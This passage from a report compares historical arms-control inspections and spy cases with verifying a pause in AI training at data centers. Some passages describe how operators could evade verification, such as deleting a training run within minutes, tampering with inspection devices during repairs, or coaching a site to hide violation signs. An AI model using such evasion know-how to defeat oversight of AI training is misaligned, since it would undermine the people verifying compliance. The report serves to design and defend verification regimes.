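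Because almost every right was reciprocal, each government knew that if it obstructed inspectors at its own plant, its inspectors could face the same obstruction at the other. In April 1988, the United States also showed a Soviet delegation in New Mexico a full-scale model of its proposed scanning equipment. This gave the Soviets a chance to study the equipment long before it reached Votkinsk, though it didn't prevent the later dispute.

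Hercules had to meet obligations that two governments had negotiated. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Arms Control* (1991) that future agreements should give affected contractors a chance to respond to proposals regarding their property. It also found the cost of the inspections hard to identify, since agencies didn't always record treaty work separately. Neither the audit's summary nor the official history gives the cost of the inspections to Hercules, which an AI developer would most want to know.

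Years of residence also brought the two sides together socially. The Soviet inspectors in Utah attended sports events and spoke at service clubs, always with escorts, but could not visit private homes. The Moscow Times (2012) reported lasting friendships and marriages at Votkinsk after the Soviet Defense Ministry hired young language graduates to work with the Americans. George Connell, one of the first American commanders there, later became a vice president at Raytheon, a missile manufacturer. None of this implies wrongdoing, but an AI developer would have to expect inspectors who stayed for years to make friends among the staff and eventually look for other jobs.

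### Two hours' notice at the centrifuge hall

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Fuel for power reactors typically contains up to 5 percent, and anything above 20 percent counts as highly enriched and is potentially usable in weapons. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, and a plant links thousands of them into groups called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects and runs them.

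Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to confirm that commercial enrichment plants made no bomb material. Their best evidence was in the cascade halls, but access to the halls could also reveal the owners' centrifuge designs. A leaked design could erase a company's technical lead and help another country build the weapons that the inspections were supposed to prevent. Leaked AI training methods would pose both kinds of risk during a pause.

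For over a decade, disagreements, particularly about access to sensitive areas, blocked a standard approach to inspecting enrichment plants. The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which brought together the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Australia and two inspectorates, produced one in the early 1980s. Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017) uses government files to reconstruct a split among Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, though they ran a joint enrichment program. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle inspection terms for their own plant alone.

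The negotiators never resolved some of their larger differences, including whether inspectors should look for undeclared material, but they agreed on technical measures that each government could accept for its own reasons. Governments negotiating over AI might similarly agree on seals and cameras while disputing the purpose of a pause.

In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) studied how little access inspectors would need at a centrifuge plant under construction at Portsmouth, Ohio. They considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and degrees of access, found 84 worth pursuing, and merged these into ten strategies. In the most intrusive, inspectors would carry radiation detectors among the centrifuges on the cascade floor every week or month. This location offered the best evidence but exposed the most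 technology. In other strategies, inspectors would take readings from an overhead crane, from the roof, or through openings in the wall.

Gordon and colleagues also asked whether plant staff could take the measurements while the inspector waited outside. They rejected having an employee carry the inspectorate's video camera around, because the operator could misrepresent where it was or what it was recording. If the operator carried sealed radiation detectors, a separate device would be needed to prove where they were. The researchers had not established whether any of the ten strategies would be effective, and the United States abandoned the Portsmouth project in 1985.

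The six governments settled on occasional surprise visits to the halls, backed by seals and by radiation measurements taken without opening the equipment. Operators had to admit inspectors within two hours of a request. According to Laughter (2009), in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory report *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs*, this delay gave operators enough time to protect proprietary information but not to remove all the evidence of illicit enrichment.

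A two-hour delay would be riskier at an AI data center. In that time a plant operator can cover a sensitive component but can't rebuild the pipework and clean away every trace of uranium, whereas a data center operator can stop a training run and delete its files within minutes. A delay for covering screens would be safe only if network taps or other instruments had already recorded the evidence where the operator couldn't alter it.

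Laughter describes the approach as a model for plants in other countries, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's 2017 document *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards* still lists surprise access to cascade halls among the checks. The approach did not end disputes over access, though. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and the IAEA had to negotiate a view of the surrounding pipes and valves. The original approach also takes so much labor that it has become expensive at larger plants. A data center with tens of thousands of chips would have the same difficulty.

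There is no well-known case of an inspector stealing a centrifuge design. The most damaging known theft was by an employee, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. That happened before the six governments had agreed on inspections, so it isn't evidence of how well their restrictions worked. It does suggest that a host should compare the risk from inspectors with the risk it already faces from employees.

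### Managed access at chemical plants

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, routinely check that chemical plants match their declarations and are not making weapons. The companies worry about revealing their catalysts, operating temperatures, yields and customer lists. The convention also lets one member state demand a prompt "challenge inspection" of any site in another, including a military base, where the host may have secrets unrelated to chemistry.

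The convention protects such secrets mainly through managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. The host can also let inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of showing them all, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

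Suppose inspectors suspect that a covered tank contains nerve agent. The host might leave the control panel covered but let them test the tank's contents for listed chemicals. The inspectors' software can compare a sample with a database of relevant chemicals and display only the matches, so the company does not have to reveal the rest of the mixture. This works because governments agreed in advance on lists of chemicals. Inspectors at a data center would have no comparable list of programs that count as training.

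The convention's confidentiality rules cover what happens to information after an inspector has seen it. Staff receive only the information their work requires, and inspection reports should contain only facts relevant to compliance. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. But the organization accepts no liability if an employee breaks the rules, so a company whose valuable process is leaked can't recover its loss from the organization.

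The inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to industrial plants, and there is no well-known case of one selling a company's secrets. But inspectors have leaked other confidential material. In 2020 the organization announced that two former inspectors had breached its rules over an inquiry into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The dispute was about the inquiry's findings rather than industrial secrets, but a secrecy agreement did not stop people who felt strongly enough to break it.

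Challenge inspections have been tested much less. Britain practiced managed access at its own military sites while governments were still negotiating the convention, but no member state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The routine visits therefore provide little evidence of how managed access would work at a site where a hostile state expected to find a violation. The United States also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis, which protects companies but limits inspectors to the analysis they can do in the country.

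### Preparing a site for inspection

Hercules had about seven months between the signing of the INF Treaty and the arrival of Soviet inspectors. To help other sites prepare better, the US Defense Department set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program in the early 1990s. Its specialists advised military facilities and contractors on what inspectors could demand, helped them identify exposed secrets, and ran practice inspections. They also looked for cheap precautions, since a company whose first instinct is to close a building may only need to move a document or cover a label.

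Practice inspections are useful because hosts are poor judges of what an outsider can infer. An engineer who walks past a machine every day may not realize that its size reveals its capacity. At a data center, a practice team could tour the halls with the screens covered, then write down everything it inferred about the cluster. The developer could use that list to decide what else to cover and to learn which of its fears were unfounded.

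Preparation can also help a developer cheat, because a team that knows which signs inspectors look for can teach a site to hide them. The team may do this unintentionally if the developer hasn't told it about a violation. The verifier should therefore see the list of protected items and approve another way to check each one before inspections begin. The American program's effectiveness is also hard to judge, because counting the sites trained doesn't reveal how many secrets would have leaked without the training.

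### A green light in place of a measurement

The problem is harder in nuclear disarmament, where an inspector may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead before watching its owner dismantle it. Radiation measurements can provide good evidence, but detailed ones also reveal information about the warhead's design. If the inspector comes from a country without nuclear weapons, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the owner from helping that country make them.

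INF inspectors had used a simpler form of this check. At former missile bases, they had to distinguish SS-20s from SS-25s in closed canisters. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team visited one base of each type in 1989 and measured the radiation from the warheads, and Soviet escorts confirmed the results. Inspectors compared later readings with these measurements. The readings were coarse enough that the Soviets let the Americans see them.

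Britain and Norway began working in 2007 on a way to use more revealing measurements without showing them to anyone. They developed an information barrier, a device that analyzes a measurement internally and displays only whether the object passes. A detector recorded the gamma rays from a container, and the electronics checked them for plutonium of the right composition, then showed a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure.

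Britain and Norway also rehearsed the surrounding inspection in a 2009 exercise in Norway. They exchanged roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. Because no real warhead was at risk, the countries could test escorts, seals and procedures, but they couldn't learn how a host would behave when it had real secrets to protect.

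Much of the difficulty is getting both sides to trust the measuring device. The host fears that it secretly stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspector fears that the host can make it show a passing result on demand. One remedy is to build several identical devices, pick one at random for the inspection, and take another apart. The inspector can't take the used device home, because it may still contain traces of the secret measurement. The check therefore depends on the copies being identical, which is easier to establish for a simple circuit than for a modern processor.

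A device that outputs only yes or no can still reveal a secret if the inspector can keep changing the question. Suppose a model's confidential size is one of 1,024 equally spaced values. An inspector who repeatedly asks whether the size is in the upper half of the remaining values will find it after ten answers. The parties need to fix the question and the threshold in advance and limit how many times anyone can change them.

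The sealed room in Cankaya's design for AI verification is an information barrier on a much larger scale. It has to run some of the most complex software in the world, while the British-Norwegian device only had to recognize a pattern of radiation. No disarmament treaty has yet relied on even the simpler kind of barrier to identify warheads.

### The inspections that never happened

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but does not provide for inspectors. Between 1995 and 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added them. The inspectors would have had to determine whether laboratories, vaccine plants and drug factories were doing only peaceful work, which no simple measurement could show. A fermenter, the tank in which companies grow microbes, can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a legitimate laboratory may need to keep the same dangerous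 organism that a weapon would use.

Much of the useful evidence was therefore close to the companies' trade secrets. Inspectors would want to know which strain a plant used, how it grew the strain, and what it did with the product. A drug company might have spent years improving that strain, and a thief could grow an unlimited supply from a single drop. The strain resembles an AI model's weights, and the growing conditions resemble its training recipe.

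Several governments held trial inspections in the 1990s to see whether managed access could protect such secrets. Canada and the Netherlands ran one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain ran others at home. The organizers generally reported that inspectors could learn something useful without seeing confidential details. The trials showed that hosts and inspectors could work out acceptable procedures, but they could not measure the risk from a spy, because the sites had agreed to take part and the visitors weren't trying to steal anything.

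A less friendly inspection took place in 1994, when Russian officials visited two Pfizer sites in the United States under a separate arrangement among Russia, Britain and the United States to settle suspicions about biological weapons. The visits seem to have hardened the American drug industry's attitude to inspections. Its main trade association, PhRMA, would accept investigations of specific, well-founded suspicions but opposed routine visits. It feared that inspectors would learn about strains and production methods, and that the mere presence of weapons inspectors would damage a company's reputation.

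The chairman's compromise text of spring 2001 largely met these objections. It provided for short routine visits, announced two weeks in advance, with the host deciding how much to show. But each concession made the visits less likely to catch a violator. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, arguing that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and that it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". The negotiations collapsed, and the protocol never came into force.

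How much the trade-secret argument mattered is still disputed. Supporters of the protocol pointed out that European governments were ready to accept the text even though their companies had secrets too. They thought the US government overstated a problem that the draft had largely solved. Some suspected that it mainly wanted to protect its own biodefense work. Six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects that included building a small germ factory from commercially available equipment.

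Others believed the American doubts about verification were sincere. The Soviet Union had hidden an enormous weapons program partly inside civilian institutes, and a two-day visit might not have exposed it. Some industry experts also thought the proposed inspections were too weak, and wanted larger, better-trained teams with more time. Because the United States had several possible motives for rejecting the protocol, the public record doesn't show whether it would have accepted the protocol if PhRMA had supported it. The industry's objections probably mattered most earlier, when they helped shape a text that was then easy to dismiss as ineffective.

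### How well these precedents fit an AI data center

Inspectors can measure physical properties such as a missile's length or uranium's enrichment level without learning how the missile or the centrifuge works. Training and inference also differ physically, but they differ in software too, and the operator can rewrite that software to disguise the physical signs. The table matches each kind of inspection with the closest check at a data center.

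| Precedent | Basis of the check | Nearest check at a data center | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF plant gates | Size and number of missile stages | Counting chips and servers at the gate | Training need not produce a large object |
| Centrifuge halls | Enrichment level, seals and surprise visits | Power and traffic readings, with surprise visits | The operator can erase evidence in minutes |
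| Managed access to chemical plants | Presence of listed chemicals | Whether a job uses an approved model | No agreed list defines training code |
| Information barriers | Radiation against a fixed threshold | Verdict from a sealed room | The room has to run complex software |
| Draft biological protocol | Records, interviews and limited access | Logs, interviews and limited access to code | The evidence overlaps with the secrets |

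The gate at Votkinsk is a good model for a pause in which the chips are off. After an initial check of the equipment inside the hall, inspectors could stay outside, count the servers going in and out, and read a power meter. This would protect methods particularly well. But a gate can't stop a secretly trained model the way it could stop a missile, because a model can leave over a cable or on a small drive.

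*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) draws on nuclear precedents because frontier training needs huge, visible buildings and chips from very few suppliers. One check it discusses sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the computation. If the chip is supposed to be idle, this comes close to measuring a missile through its canister. If the operator says the chip is serving customers, the auditor already expects it to be busy and learns very little.

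For a site that keeps serving customers, the drug factory is the more worrying comparison. The same equipment can do permitted or forbidden work, and the most direct way to tell which is to examine what the company most wants to hide. The biological weapons negotiators had no machine that could examine a strain or a production record and reveal only whether it was legitimate. For AI, the sealed room may be able to do this. If it doesn't work, developers and governments will have to bargain over how much code and how many logs inspectors may read.

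## Spy cases: inspectors and officials recruited, targeted or used as cover

An intelligence service can exploit inspectors in four ways. It can place its own officer on the inspection team, recruit someone already working for the inspectorate, hack the inspectorate's computers, or hide something in the inspectors' equipment without their knowledge. Each method has some public evidence, ranging in strength from a guilty plea to a politician's accusation. The recruitment cases involve officials who were not weapons inspectors.

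| Method | Case | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officer placed on the team | UN inspections in Iraq, 1990s | Reported, largely from unnamed officials; Washington admitted a related eavesdropping operation |
| Official recruited | John Rogers, US Federal Reserve | A court convicted him of lying to investigators, but not of conspiring to steal secrets |
| Former official volunteers | Charles Eccleston, US nuclear regulator | Guilty plea after an FBI sting |
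| Inspectorate hacked | Chemical weapons inspectorate, The Hague, 2018 | Dutch government finding; American charges not proved in court |
| Equipment used secretly | UN cameras in Iraq, from 1996 | Reported; the White House would not comment directly |
| Several | Iran's claims about nuclear inspectors | Alleged |

### Intelligence officers among the UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, began work in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its banned missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. More than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999), a New York Times analysis. UNSCOM never had an intelligence section and borrowed specialists from governments. In January 1999, Time reported that 40 or more countries had contributed. France, Britain and Russia had sent intelligence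 and weapons experts, including a senior KGB officer who had once served in New York.

UNSCOM needed these people because few others could recognize a hidden weapons program. An AI inspectorate would face a similar shortage. Most of the people best able to recognize a disguised training run work for AI developers, and some of the rest work for intelligence services.

UNSCOM's inspectors in Iraq took up eavesdropping gradually. In 1995, a defecting general revealed that two Iraqi security organizations that guarded Saddam Hussein were also hiding weapons material. Inspectors began carrying radio scanners from Israeli intelligence in their backpacks to listen to these organizations, and British analysts reviewed the recordings, 99 percent of which were useless. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's leaders worried that the Iraqis would search an inspector and find the equipment.

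Time reported that American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff in March 1998 and hid automatic listening devices there. The devices sent signals by satellite to the National Security Agency in Maryland. According to a Boston Globe article republished by Global Policy Forum, Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, said the United States had pressed the British and Israelis to stop helping and had taken over the eavesdropping. Weiner adds that only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to the new system.

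The Clinton administration admitted part of this. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, it confirmed installing equipment to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio messages and said UNSCOM had asked for it. The Americans gave the messages relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard its weapons and its leaders.

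That overlap would exist at an AI data center too, since a log that shows whether training has stopped may also describe how the developer trains. If a government lends an inspectorate the computers that read such logs and receives the raw data first, the government can keep whatever the inspectors don't need, as Washington did. Cankaya's sealed room is meant to prevent this by keeping the raw data on the host's site.

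According to press reports described in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, Ritter wrote in a then-forthcoming book that the CIA had put covert paramilitary operatives on inspection teams. He also said that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organized it. The book reportedly did not offer proof of all its claims, and the White House disputed Ritter's reliability.

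### Antennas in the inspectors' cameras

UNSCOM used video cameras to watch Iraqi sites when its inspectors were elsewhere. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters. In 1999, The Washington Post reported that the technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

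Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this from the operation Washington had admitted. UNSCOM reportedly knew nothing about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. According to CBS News, the Post identified the technicians who installed and maintained the system as intelligence operatives. A White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether UNSCOM had been told. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, denied knowing of such an operation.

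This is probably the most instructive of the Iraqi cases for an AI data center, because plans for verifying a pause rely heavily on installed equipment. Network taps, cameras and power meters would stay in the building for years and need repairs. An honest inspector who passed every background check could still be working beside a compromised device. The host therefore needs to examine replacement parts as carefully as the original equipment and watch every repair. The verifier needs to do the same, because the host could use a repair to make a device report false readings.

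### What the spying cost UNSCOM

The dates don't support the conclusion that American spying got the inspectors thrown out. Iraq banned inspections on August 5, 1998, and monitoring on October 31, before the most damaging press reports of the spying appeared in January and March 1999. Saddam Hussein had been calling the inspectors CIA agents for years, and he also had weapons programs to hide. The UN withdrew its staff in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

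The strikes made the accusations more plausible. William Arkin, a defense analyst writing in The Washington Post, found that on a list of 100 targets, 49 were connected with the Iraqi regime and only 13 with banned weapons or missiles. He wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the bombing folders. The White House said nobody had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to change the regime. Other officials conceded to Time that the intercepted messages could help in choosing targets, but said the help was moderate.

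After that, Iraq refused to readmit inspectors until the UN lifted sanctions, Russia wanted UNSCOM abolished, and Butler announced that he would not seek another term. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, under a new organization. The spying probably did more to keep inspectors out than to cause their original expulsion.

A UN panel recommended in March 1999 that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts lent by governments. This gives governments less control over inspectors' careers, but it can't exclude a spy who applies for the job. When the new inspectors reached Baghdad, their chief, Hans Blix, "could not rule out the possibility" of spies on the team, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. Blix promised to send home any who were discovered.

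### Iran's accusations and its closed sites

Iran has made similar but unproven accusations against IAEA inspectors, on much weaker evidence. In July 2025, a month after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, a senior member of parliament said that Iranians had found spy chips in inspectors' shoes. Iran International's *'IAEA is eye of Mossad and CIA,' Supreme Leader's daily says* (2025) reports that claim and a hard-line newspaper's call to "blind the eyes of Mossad and the CIA". President Masoud Pezeshkian said more cautiously that Israeli intelligence may have obtained sensitive information from inspectors, according to Rudaw.

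Iran's parliament nevertheless accused the agency of supplying intelligence that had helped the attackers, and passed a law making every inspection subject to approval by the country's highest security council. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* says the law banned new cameras, access for inspectors, and reporting to the agency, and that Iran expelled inspectors on July 4. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran announced a further suspension that September, after the UN reimposed sanctions.

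The bombed sites were still closed to inspectors in November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections of the previous quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency can't account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which inspectors should normally check every month. Iran officially attributed its position that month to the threat of further American attacks, and *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (ANI, 2026) reports another refusal at the end of the month. Iran may sincerely fear spies, but it also has military and diplomatic reasons to keep inspectors out, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

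One Iranian complaint has a firmer basis. In November 2026 the United States offered informants as much as $20 million, and perhaps help relocating abroad, for details of Iran's nuclear sites, equipment and scientists, according to Al-Monitor's *US offers $20 mn reward for info on 'Iran's nuclear program'* (2026). Inspectors who have worked in Iran know a good deal about all three. Iran wrote to the IAEA about the offer and stressed the need to keep the agency's information confidential, the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports. There is no sign that an inspector has responded, but a public reward can reach anyone with relevant knowledge, including people who left the inspectorate years ago, without an intelligence officer approaching them.

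Iraq and Iran had reason to fear that inspectors' knowledge would be used to target bombs. A state that hosts AI data centers might have the same worry, particularly if it regards them as military assets. Even without seeing any code, an inspector learns where power enters the building and which part of the cooling system has no backup.

### Hackers outside the inspectorate

On April 13, 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped a Russian team near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's letter to parliament, *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), says that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, were preparing to break into the organization's networks with equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic. The Dutch escorted them out of the country the same day and kept the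 equipment. Their investigation showed that the Russians had also used it in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia.

American prosecutors charged seven GRU officers that October. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the team in The Hague was four men with diplomatic passports, who had put their equipment in the trunk of a rental car next to the inspectorate's property. They allegedly planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory that was analyzing the chemical Britain had linked to the poisoning of a former GRU officer. Prosecutors have not proved these accusations in court, but the Dutch account independently supports the central one.

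The same indictment describes attacks on anti-doping officials, whose work resembles that of inspectors. When the hackers could not break in remotely from Russia, a team allegedly traveled to where the officials were staying. At a conference in Lausanne in 2016, the team allegedly broke into a hotel's Wi-Fi network and used it to get into a senior Canadian official's laptop. Colleagues elsewhere then used the stolen credentials to break into the computer systems of the official's organization in Canada.

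Resident inspectors at a data center would face this for much longer than conference guests. They would live for months in housing that the host, and probably several foreign services, could easily identify. Their home networks and personal phones would be much easier targets than the sealed room, so nothing they take home should contain site data or credentials that work inside the data center.

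The hackers behind the anti-doping attacks allegedly wanted to discredit the officials. They published medical and other private information on about 250 athletes, altered some documents, and contacted about 186 reporters to promote the leaks. A state that expected AI inspectors to report a violation could leak their emails to discredit them in the same way. Keeping only verdicts, hashes and maintenance records at the inspectorate's headquarters would help, because a thief could then publish little that would embarrass a developer.

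An inspected state also has reason to spy on the inspectorate. The IAEA said in 2025 that Iran had obtained and analyzed some of the agency's highly confidential documents, which could have shown Iran what the inspectors already knew. The agency has not said publicly whether Iran got them by hacking or in some other way.

### Recruiting an official

There is no well-known case of an international weapons inspector being convicted of selling a host's secrets to a foreign service. The closest examples come from other public bodies.

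John Rogers was a senior adviser at the US Federal Reserve with access to confidential material on interest rate decisions. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison*, he met a Chinese intelligence operative at a conference in China in 2017. Prosecutors said that over the following years Rogers taught "classes" in Chinese hotel rooms as cover for passing on information the operative had requested. He removed classification markings from documents and emailed them to his personal account. He allegedly received university professorships, money, and help with his new wife in return, and told investigators that he "owed everything" to the operative.

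In February 2026 a jury acquitted Rogers of conspiring to steal the information for Chinese intelligence, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026) reports. The jury convicted him of making a false statement, for answering "Never" when investigators asked in 2020 whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Federal Reserve. In July 2026 a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison; prosecutors had requested 60. The government's account of his recruitment remains an allegation.

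If that account is right, the approach would work well on AI inspectors. Many would be engineers or scientists who enjoy teaching and might welcome a visiting professorship. Each invitation could look harmless, and by the time somebody asked for a document, the inspector would have a career and perhaps a family life to protect.

In 2013 Charles Eccleston walked into a foreign embassy in Manila, unprompted, and offered to sell a list of more than 5,000 email accounts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had dismissed him in 2010. The commission stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, but Eccleston had not been one of them. FBI agents posing as foreign officials took over the contact and paid him for about 1,200 addresses, which were already public. In 2015 he emailed dozens of Energy Department employees a link that he believed would infect their computers,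 but the FBI had made it harmless. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison.

Eccleston had no access to the commission's systems when he made his offer. He relied on knowing the people there and what kind of email they would open. A dismissed AI inspector would still know the names, habits and jargon of a data center's staff after their badge was revoked.

### Engineers who stole from AI developers

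An intelligence service that wants AI secrets can also look for an employee to supply them. Linwei Ding, the engineer who stole Google's chip documents in the case Thiergart cited, joined the company in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment put the total above 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking between them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. In 2023, while still at Google, he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

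The indictment says that Ding pasted material into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files before uploading them, which helped him escape detection. It also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. Google did not discover the uploads until December 2023, about 19 months after they began.

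In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). The judge later set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stand. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

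Trade secrets can also go to rival developers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The civil suit involved no foreign government, but a pause inspectorate would have to worry about similar copying if its staff later took jobs with developers.

Contractors have physical access too. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that a technician who regularly enters a shared data center could plant a surveillance device or swap a component for an altered one. Operators replace servers constantly, often using local workers on short contracts. Shah and Feldman give no case of someone stealing model weights this way. Still, a spy who wants to alter hardware might find it easier to join the maintenance crew than an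 inspectorate, because people expect a technician to open the cabinets.

### What the American espionage database shows

Individual cases may not be typical. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research center, uses a database of about 170 Americans known to have spied or tried to spy since 1947 and compares them, grouped by when they began.

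Two-thirds of those who started spying between 1990 and 2007 volunteered to a foreign service, as Eccleston did. About 80 percent received no payment. Divided loyalties were a more common motive than in earlier decades, and more offenders had foreign ties. About 37 percent held no security clearance, so most had passed some form of vetting.

The payment figure does not show that money is unimportant, because some offenders hoped for money but met an undercover agent before anyone paid them. Such people are easier to catch than those with a careful professional handler. The clearance figure does not show whether vetting works, because people with clearances have far more secrets to sell and the database has no comparison group with the same access but no vetting.

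The time to detection varies widely. The FBI was involved in Eccleston's case almost from the start, while the navy's John Walker spied for the Soviet Union for about 17 years, and the FBI's own Robert Hanssen did so on and off for more than 20. Averages from known cases are probably too low because they leave out undetected spies. Even Ding's 19 months would cover much of a two-year inspector posting. The host should therefore keep access records and video for investigators long after an inspector has gone home.

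These cases don't give a recruitment rate for inspectors. Calculating one would require knowing how many inspectors foreign services had recruited and how many they had tried to recruit, or at least how many had worked where an approach was likely. Any recruits who were never caught are missing from the first number, and the second is unknown because targets don't always report approaches or even recognize them.

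Suppose, for illustration, that foreign services recruited a share *r* of UNSCOM's 7,000 inspectors and that investigators catch each recruit with probability *d*. The chance that they would have caught nobody is (1 − *rd*)^7,000, which falls below 5 percent once *rd* exceeds about 0.04 percent. If investigators catch every recruit and have caught nobody, a recruitment rate above 0.04 percent is therefore unlikely. If they catch one in a hundred, the rate could be more than 4 percent, or about 300 inspectors, and the public record could still show no cases.

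It is also unclear whom to count. A KGB officer whom Moscow sent to UNSCOM already worked for a foreign service, so "recruited" is the wrong word. Rogers counts as a convicted official but not as a convicted spy. A list of economic espionage convictions would have included Ding in January 2026 but not by September, though nothing about the files had changed.

### Would AI inspectors be worth recruiting?

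An inspector who moved between sites would be a more valuable recruit for a spy service than an engineer at any one of them. Developers guard their methods from one another, and hardly anyone has legitimate access to several frontier companies at once. Even an inspector who saw only cables and power readings could compare the sizes of rival clusters, notice which developer had bought a new kind of network, and report which site had the least careful guards. Keeping each inspector at one developer would remove this advantage, but it would also make it somewhat harder for the inspectorate to notice when one site looks unusual compared with the others.

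Money would be a persistent temptation for inspectors. Frontier developers pay some researchers millions of dollars a year, and a public inspectorate is unlikely to match that. An inspector might come to resent earning a fraction of what the developer's staff earn, and could expect to join them eventually. A promised job is also harder to detect than a bribe, because the inspector receives nothing until after leaving the inspectorate. Banning former inspectors from working for developers for some years would reduce this risk but would make it harder to hire people with the right skills, unless the inspectorate paid them during the ban.

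The design of the inspections matters at least as much as the inspectors' pay. If sealed machines read the weights and code, a recruited inspector has no training methods to sell. An intelligence service that wanted those methods would usually do better to recruit an engineer who writes them, but it might prefer an inspector if it wanted to plant a device or learn the guards' routine.

A developer or host state that is secretly training a model could also try to recruit an inspector. It would gain more from an inspector who overlooks a cable than a foreign intelligence service would gain from the same person's notes. It would also have easier access to the inspector, since it supplies the escorts and probably the housing. Stronger protection of secrets does not remove this danger, and some measures, such as confining inspectors to the site or cutting their contact with home, would increase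 the host's influence over them.

The inspectorate can limit what a corrupt inspector has to offer. If two inspectors from rival states have to check each seal together, a host would need to corrupt both. If the computations to be replayed are drawn at random only after the prover has committed to its records, an inspector has no list to sell beforehand.

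## Rules and records: clearances, compartments and confidentiality duties

Governments have long experience choosing people to handle secrets and punishing those who leak them. Their rules are mostly public, so we can easily see what an inspector would have to do. We know less about how well the rules work, because agencies publish few results and auditors have found many of those to be wrong.

### What a security clearance does

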